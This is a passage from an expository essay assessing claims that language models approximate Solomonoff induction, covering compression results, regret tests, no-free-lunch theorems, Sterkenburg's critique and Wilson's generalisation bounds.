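2. Make a program from the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed s. The program decodes x and then uses the seed to continue it.
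3. Leave the model's weights out of the program's length, because they stay fixed after training and can be built into the universal machine.
4. Add up 2 to the power of minus the length for every seed.

Wan and Mei call the total M̄(x). It cannot exceed Solomonoff's M(x) because it counts only some of the programs that print x. Training lowers the log loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises M̄(x). They conclude that training brings M̄ closer to M, and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff's.

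The first half of this argument is sound, but a lower bound can rise without getting close to the quantity it bounds. Zenil and colleagues make this objection and note that a later version of the work explicitly assumes that M̄ and M are close.

The construction establishes little, because by the same proof a predictor that ignores its context would also be an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Suppose the "model" gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, whatever it has read. Arithmetic coding then leaves every text about as long as it was. The resulting programs still print every text, and their total weight is still at most M. Dividing M̄ for the longer text by M̄ for the shorter one and normalising still gives the model's probability of one half.

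Wan and Mei's formula for the length of the compressed text also overstates the overhead. It adds two bits for every token, whereas arithmetic coding needs only about two extra bits for the whole text. On their formula, M̄'s log loss exceeds the model's by more than 2,000 bits over 1,000 tokens. But M's regret against the model has a fixed limit, so M̄ would fall further below M as the text grew. Using the correct overhead removes most of this gap, but the argument is still circular, because the construction starts with the model's probabilities and ends by recovering them.

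Wan and Mei also report that prompt examples improved a model's text classification more when the model had been less confident on them, especially for smaller models. Many other theories of learning would also predict that unfamiliar examples are more informative.

A useful theorem would bound how much worse a trained transformer predicts than the ideal predictor. Li (2026), in *Notes on the Inductive Reasoning Ability of Transformers (approximate MDL perspective)*, announces a result closer to this form. If the chosen model describes the data using at most C bits more than the shortest possible description, its total squared prediction error has a finite limit that depends on C. The result still lacks a value of C for a real transformer. If the comparison includes all programs, no algorithm can compute the shortest description, so C can't be measured directly.

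### What compression shows

The most concrete evidence that language models adapt to unfamiliar data is that they compress it well. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. The specialised formats achieved 58.5% (PNG, for images) and 30.3% (FLAC, for audio). The model's weights stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the patterns in the images and sound from its context.

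These figures leave out the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. Each dataset was only one gigabyte, so the model and the compressed data together are far larger than the original. The experiment therefore did not find a short description of the photographs in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, but it showed that a long program trained on text predicts some other kinds of data well.

Zenil and colleagues add that compression is a weak test of program search, because repetition and local patterns are enough to make most data compressible. They also object to *Understanding Is Compression* (2025), by Ziguang Li and colleagues, which draws stronger conclusions from the compression large models achieve. Shannon's theorem sets a minimum average length for encoding data from a given source. If a language model beats older compressors, that shows the older compressors were above the minimum, not that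 the model can go below it. This objection is correct, but it doesn't show that the model relies only on repetition and local patterns.

### The case against

Zenil and colleagues' main argument concerns the training loss. If the training texts have distribution P and the model has distribution Q, the expected log loss is

$$H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

where H(P) is the entropy of the texts, which the model cannot change. The second term is smallest when Q equals P. As the first section explained, nothing in this loss rewards short programs, so low loss alone doesn't make a model a Solomonoff predictor.

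That is right, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. If P is the distribution of outputs from random programs, a model that matches P predicts with a weighted average over programs. Minimising the loss reproduces whatever weighting the data contain, though with limited data the architecture and the optimiser also affect the result. Zenil and colleagues accept that a trained network might implement a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. Their argument refutes only the claim that the loss guarantees this.

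They therefore measured 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They defined a class of 177,591 deterministic programs that print the digits 0, 1 and 2, including programs that repeat a pattern and programs that compute each digit from the previous one or two. A program that prints 1 forever is 3.58 bits long, and a rule based on the two previous digits is 20.43 bits long. The class is small enough for a computer to calculate the weighted average exactly.

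The test compares each model with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. By the proof in the section on Solomonoff induction, a mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can fall at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it on any sequence. Every language model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits.

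The 3.32 bits, however, come from the choice of 0.10 as the weight. Solomonoff induction allows a regret up to the length of the shortest program for the counting code on the chosen machine. If that program took 150 bits, even the worst model would be within the limit. The relevant test is whether the regret keeps growing. Up to 256 digits, it levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits for three of the models and kept increasing for three others. The continued increase is better evidence against a fixed limit, although results up to 256 digits don't show what happens on longer sequences.

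Zenil and colleagues also trained a neural predictor on outputs from their class of programs. It fell 112 bits behind the counting code and was still losing about 5 bits per digit. They treat this as a failure, but an exact Bayesian average over the same deterministic programs would do even worse on a sequence that none of them prints, because it would give some digit a probability of zero and its loss would be infinite. A network can therefore fail this test because it has learned its training distribution accurately.

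A similar problem affects their finding that every language model gives some probability to sequences outside the class. Solomonoff's mixture also does this, because it includes many other programs.

Zenil and colleagues also tested whether the models' losses depended on program length as the weighted average's losses do. In one family of models, the larger ones came closer to the average, while in another they moved away from it. But putting a space after each digit removed most of the trend in the first family. The method also ignores any probability that a model gives to tokens other than the three digits, and one model gave those other tokens up to 83% of the total. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they have not established any effect of model size.

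### The separate forecast about self-improvement

Alongside this argument, Zenil and colleagues forecast that AI will not rapidly improve itself soon without what they call "symbolic model synthesis", which means building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models. If a new model trains only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs, the best possible result is an exact copy, so imitation alone gives no direction for improvement. This central point doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

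This is true of pure imitation, but Zenil and colleagues exclude systems that test their own proposals against the rules of a game, a proof checker or an experiment, and they accept that a neural network might carry out the synthesis internally. They also write that the frontier systems Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical language models. Their paper gives no probability or date for advanced AI. Even if they are right about how language models predict, the forecast needs separate evidence about what current systems can do with tools and outside feedback.

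### Tests that could separate the views

A better test would use sequences whose programs are short and easy to find but whose local statistics look random. For example, suppose each bit is the parity of the bits 3 and 10 places back. Unless the first ten bits are all zero, the sequence repeats every 1,023 bits. Within one cycle, every string of nine bits except all zeros occurs twice, followed once by 0 and once by 1, so a model that counts what follows the last nine bits learns almost nothing. Counting what follows the last ten bits doesn't help until the cycle repeats.

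An average over rules of this kind would do far better, because there are only 45 ways to choose two places from the last ten. It would lose 10 bits on the first ten bits, which no rule can predict, and at most log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, from dividing its weight among the 45 rules. Its total loss on a 256-bit sequence would therefore be at most about 15.5 bits, compared with about 256 for the counting model. A language model whose loss came close to 15.5 bits on many such sequences would be doing something much more like weighing programs than counting.

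Zenil and colleagues recommend this general design. Another of their experiments used 11,250 rules, some of which are similar. In that experiment, they showed each predictor the first 16 bits of a sequence and scored its guesses for the next 64. A small transformer got 54.4% right, and an average over the rules that fitted the first 16 bits got 74.8%. But they trained the transformer from scratch on those 16 bits alone, so it could not learn how to learn from context. The average also used a list of rules that included the right one.

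Favouring short programs did not help in that experiment. An average that gave more weight to shorter descriptions scored 65.4%, while one with equal weights scored 74.8%. The advantage over the transformer came from having a suitable list of rules.

The same experiment does support their point about compression. Context tree weighting had a log loss of 0.81 bits per symbol and the transformer 6.89, but their accuracy on the continuation was almost the same, at 53.8% and 54.4%. Two predictors can therefore differ greatly in compression and still find the underlying rule about equally well.

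A model's failure to predict a sequence with a short program is informative only if some efficient predictor could have succeeded. By definition, no efficient model can predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator noticeably better than by guessing. Parity rules are a fairer test because a computer can check all 45 almost instantly. But gradient descent has trouble learning hidden parities, and learning them would do little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary text, so a model that failed this test might still average over other kinds of programs.

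In the KoLMogorov Test (Yoran et al., 2025), a model sees a sequence and has to write the shortest program that prints it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on both natural and artificial sequences, but much stronger models have appeared since. A model can also pass such a test without averaging over programs in its next-token predictions. Given the parity sequence, for example, it could write code that tries all 45 rules and keeps the one that fits. That would be a search over programs, but it would happen in the text the model writes and the code it runs, not within a single forward pass.

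## Does a preference for short programs explain why networks generalise?

A network generalises when it gives good answers to inputs that were not in its training data. Experiments have found that networks favour simple functions by several measures, although seldom by program length. To explain generalisation, this preference must be combined with a reason why simple functions tend to be right, and with a definition of "simple" that was not chosen to fit the results.

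### Why data alone cannot settle a prediction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict what it returns for 0.

The observations don't favour 0 over any other answer, even though the function seems to return its input. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the observations, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them return 0 for the input 0, and the same number return each of the other possible answers. In general, if we have seen m of n inputs and there are k possible outputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and they split evenly over the k answers at any new input.

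Researchers call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a more general version, in which all classifiers perform equally well on average over all possible sources of data.

After the three observations, a Bayesian who started with equal weight on every function still gives each possible answer for 0 a probability of 1/19. Testing on held-out examples doesn't help either. If we draw functions at random from those that fit until one also gets five further inputs right, we need about 2.5 million draws on average, and that function still has only a 1 in 19 chance of being right on each of the remaining 11 inputs.

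Nor is it enough to prefer a small class of functions. Consider

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

The extra term in f₂ is zero at all three observed inputs, so f₂ also fits perfectly, but it returns 9 for the input 0. Choosing a function from a small class reduces the risk that it fits the training data by luck, but class size alone gives no reason to prefer f₁, because both functions belong to classes of 361. The class containing f₁ is the straight lines, and the one containing f₂ is the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. f₂ also belongs to the larger class of cubic polynomials, which has 130,321 members.

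Adding x³ − 4x² to every straight line gives a class that looks contrived, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that classical measures of flexibility are the same for this class as for the straight lines. These measures don't change if we relabel the outputs at each input in some fixed way, and adding x³ − 4x² is one such relabelling. Classical theory therefore gives a reason to choose a small class, but no reason to choose the straight lines over this one.

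### Why past experience does not settle it either

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that success on earlier problems does not justify a preference for straight lines, because learning from earlier problems is itself a learning problem. There are 19¹⁹ possible functions in the example, so we can number them. We can then treat a series of problems as one large function, which takes a problem's place in the series and returns the number of the correct function. The earlier problems give known values of this large function, and the next problem is a new input. By the same count as before, each of the 19¹⁹ possibilities for the next problem is equally common among the large functions that match the known values.

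They illustrate this with a simple model of evolution. Each creature in an enormous population computes a fixed function, and it survives a day only if it returns that day's input unchanged. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will survive the fourth day, the same proportion as if there had been no selection. The survivors do better only if suitable functions were more common in the initial population.

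*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the argument to scientists. A scientist who chooses from a list of favourite algorithms is in effect a learning algorithm, so when two scientists choose differently from the same list, the theorems give no reason in advance to prefer either choice.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are unusually simple. They prove a no-free-lunch theorem based on the fact that random data cannot be compressed. On random labels, a classifier's total loss in bits can be lower than that of guessing by little more than the number of bits needed to describe the classifier. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a 10,000-bit classifier can therefore reduce the loss by only about 1%. But for most of the real datasets they tried, they compressed the labels well below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables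 of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images. Networks designed for photographs generalised on these too, although the data had no spatial structure.

This is good evidence that networks and real data have compatible biases. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute it, but they object that arguing from past success means assuming that new problems will resemble old ones. The seriousness of this objection depends on what we want to explain. A measured match between networks and data is a reasonable explanation of why today's networks work on today's data, but it doesn't explain why anyone should have expected the match.

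### Sterkenburg's case

Solomonoff induction combines a preference for short programs with a proof that it predicts well, but Sterkenburg argues that the proof does not support the preference.

His argument starts from the fact that every predictor has a simplicity bias under some coding. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a code that gives shorter codewords to texts to which the predictor assigns higher probability. If a learner gives f₂ a probability of one half, the corresponding code uses one bit for f₂. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore rules nothing out until someone specifies the code.

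Which programs count as short depends on the universal machine that runs them. The length of the shortest program for a text differs between any two such machines by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less per symbol as the text gets longer. For a particular text, however, the choice of machine can change the probability by any factor. For example, building a record of 1,000 coin tosses into the machine can raise the record's probability from around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to one half. For any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge, however long the sequence runs.

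Sterkenburg then asks which property of the mixture makes it predict well. The proof of the regret bound uses only dominance, which means that the mixture's probability for any text is at least wᵢ times the probability given by program i. The proof therefore works for any positive weights. In the earlier pool of two programs, the regret limits were 10 bits against the alternating program and 3 bits against the coin program. If the two weights are swapped, the limits are swapped too, and the guarantee still covers both programs even though the weights no longer favour the shorter one.

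An infinite pool forces some preference for short programs, but this preference is too weak to explain why a network learns one function rather than another from a realistic amount of data. Since the weights add up to at most 1, fewer than 1,024 programs can have a weight above 1/1,024, so every program beyond some length must have a weight no greater than that. But that length could be a billion bits, and the weights of shorter programs can be in any order. With realistic amounts of data, the weights matter a great deal because they determine how much regret the bound allows, but then the choice of machine matters too.

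The guarantee also applies only to an uncomputable predictor. Any computable approximation loses it, and Sterkenburg adds that two approximations need not agree even in the limit. He credits Sven Neth with the point that a supporter of Solomonoff induction cannot claim both that a computable approximation is good enough and that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, because only the uncomputable predictors are sure to converge. Without the guarantee, the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

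Sterkenburg applies this to the experiments in which Mingard and colleagues found that random networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. He considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating it as evidence of a bias towards "the" universal prior, because researchers would still have to work out which kinds of data suit this particular bias. Parity supports his objection, since it is simple by program length but complex by sensitivity.

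### Program length relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the programming language. They propose measuring program length relative to all the information the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. Someone with only a bare computer needs the full text of *Hamlet* to specify the play. Someone who also has a decompression program needs only a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command. On this view, a program is short if the learner needs little extra information to specify it, whether or not it is simple in any absolute sense.

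Formally, they give the universal machine a second tape, q, which contains all the available information and which programs can look things up in. Let M^q be Solomonoff's predictor on this machine, and let p be the code of a rival predictor. Their main theorem says that, on any text x,

$$\text{regret of } M^q \text{ against } p \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c$$

where M^{p,q} is the same predictor with the rival's code added to the tape, and c depends only on the reference machine. The logarithm is the number of bits that the rival's code would save M^q on this text. It measures what the rival's code already contains about the text that q does not.

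The proof is that if M^q had the rival's code, it could run the rival and do at least as well, up to a constant. Its regret is therefore at most what it loses by not having the code.

This improves on the usual bound, which depends on the length of the rival's program. A rival that stores the results of 1,000 future coin tosses can beat M^q by about 1,000 bits. If it instead stores a million random digits unrelated to the text, its program is very long, but knowing those digits would not reduce M^q's loss, so the regret is still small.

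A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. If a procedure uses q, r bits of new code and any amount of randomness, the predictor it produces will contain on average at most about r bits of extra information about the text. An engineer who adds 500 bits of code can therefore expect to beat M^q by at most about 500 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that the engineer's thinking is a computation that starts from available information.

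In the theory, old data can be either the beginning of the current text or the contents of the reference tape, and the predictions differ. If the current text begins with a million zeros, M^q assigns a probability close to 1 to another zero. If the zeros are only on the reference tape and a new text is starting, M^q must still assign a noticeable probability to a one, because the new text may follow a different rule. A trained language model starting a new document is closer to the second case.

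### How much of the criticism this answers

The proposal deals with much of the problem of choosing a machine. If we have access to a better-suited machine, its description is already in q, and a short program can call it. However, the constant c still depends on the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues say a suitable choice makes all such constants small, but this is an extra argument for particular machines. Sterkenburg thinks such arguments look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases.

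It also changes what the theory claims. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no predictor we could realistically build will do much better than M^q. They do not promise that M^q will predict accurately, because the world may follow no pattern that it can find. This claim is a coherent answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, but it still relies on dominance, as Sterkenburg said.

The main weakness of this explanation of neural networks is that it puts no limit on running time. It treats anything an unlimited search could derive from q as available, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer. M^q could also break ciphers, as even the bounded version of Solomonoff induction can in principle. M^q may therefore be far better than every real learner, so proving that no realistic learner beats it doesn't explain why networks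 do as well as they do. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the tradeoff between data and computing time out of their paper.

The theorem also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If we instead count mistakes in naming the next bit, there is a text on which M^q is wrong every time. Either always answering 0 or always answering 1 would be right on at least half of that text. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the text is uncomputable and unlikely to occur naturally.

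### The evidence from real networks

In the abstract of their paper, they refer to evidence that frontier AI systems "roughly approximate" this ideal, but in the paper itself they call the evidence preliminary. Earlier sections described much of it, including the experiments with random weights, Jacot's theorem about circuits, and the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs. None of that work shows that a network comes close to the ideal predictor. Wan and Mei claim to have proved that language models do, but their argument is circular.

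The paper also cites a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide feedforward network's weight space corresponds to functions that much narrower networks can compute. Narrow networks correspond to small circuits, which are not the same as short programs.

Goldblum and colleagues came closest to directly measuring a preference for short programs in a large language model. They defined a small language of expressions that generate number sequences, and found that GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with shorter expressions. Larger versions had a stronger preference. This is evidence of a bias towards short descriptions in a language the researchers specified. But the language was very limited, GPT-3 dates from 2020, and preferring simple sequences falls far short of computing a weighted average over programs.

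Ebtekar and colleagues say they do not yet know whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs, or what it implies for practical training. They also point out that the ability to represent any function explains nothing about generalisation, since even histograms can approximate arbitrary functions. The evidence so far suggests that networks share some of the preferences of M^q, but not yet that they approximate it.

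### Wilson's alternative

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that existing theory already explains much of the behaviour that people find puzzling in neural networks. For example, a network can be flexible enough to memorise random labels and still generalise well on real ones. Wilson attributes this to a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner can represent almost anything but prefers some solutions to others that fit equally well.

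He shows the same behaviour in polynomials. The learner minimises its error on the data plus a penalty

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 1,024 times as much as a constant of the same size, so the learner uses high powers only when the data require them. With a penalty of this kind, a polynomial of degree 150 described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly. In another test, Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a penalised one of degree 15, on three problems and with various amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better every time.

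To explain why such learners generalise, he uses a bound that is decades old. We choose a prior probability P(h) for every possible function h before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples, every function satisfies

$$\text{error on new examples} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Wilson substitutes Solomonoff's prior, which makes the first term in the square root proportional to the length of the shortest program for h given the architecture. This length is at most the size of the trained network's compressed file, plus a small correction. If a network trained on a million examples compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 99% confidence its error on new examples is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised a million random yes-or-no labels needs about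 a million bits, which raises the bound on its error to 59%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

The bound holds for any prior, including one that played no part in training, although a poor choice makes it loose. Wilson's use of program length therefore does not depend on the universal prior being special, which fits Sterkenburg's view better than it might seem. The bound explains why a network with a low training error and a small file will do well on new data, but not why training produced such a network.

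Ebtekar and colleagues raise a related objection. A flexible learner with a soft preference can always fit its training data, but its preference protects it from overfitting only if that preference suits the problem. Wilson's bound also requires new examples to come from the same source as the old ones, an assumption the theorem about M^q doesn't need. Wilson lists representation learning and in-context learning among the ways neural networks are relatively distinctive, and he doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood.

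### What would favour either side

Sterkenburg and Ebtekar et al. agree that a learner needs a bias that does not come from the data, that any bias counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, and that no computable predictor has the universal guarantee. They disagree about whether the uncomputable ideal helps to explain the learners we have.

An experiment could test whether a preference for short programs explains generalisation only if the researchers fixed the programming language and the available information before measuring anything. Otherwise, they could make any successful solution count as a short program by choosing a language and information that suit it. They could then choose tasks that all have fast solutions, rank them by program length, and count how many examples different networks need to learn each one. If the same ranking predicted the results for transformers,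 recurrent networks and convolutional networks, program length would help explain why networks generalise. The case for Sterkenburg's advice to study each bias separately would be stronger if each architecture needed its own measure of simplicity.

Results on parity so far favour Sterkenburg's view, because recurrent networks learn it far more easily than single-pass transformers, even though the program is the same length for both. Transformers find parity much easier when they write out the intermediate steps, so architecture may matter less in systems that reason at length or run code.

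A more specific test would vary whether a network has already learned subroutines that are useful for a task. Suppose the shortest program for the task is 500 bits long from scratch, but only 50 bits long with a certain library of subroutines. Access to the library could then reduce an ideal predictor's total loss on the task by up to about 450 bits. Researchers could train one network on material that teaches the subroutines and another on similar material that does not, then compare their total losses as they learn the task. Any theory of learning predicts that relevant experience will reduce loss somewhat. The results would strongly support Ebtekar and colleagues if the reductions followed the differences in program length across many tasks and libraries, even where the training material looked nothing like the task.
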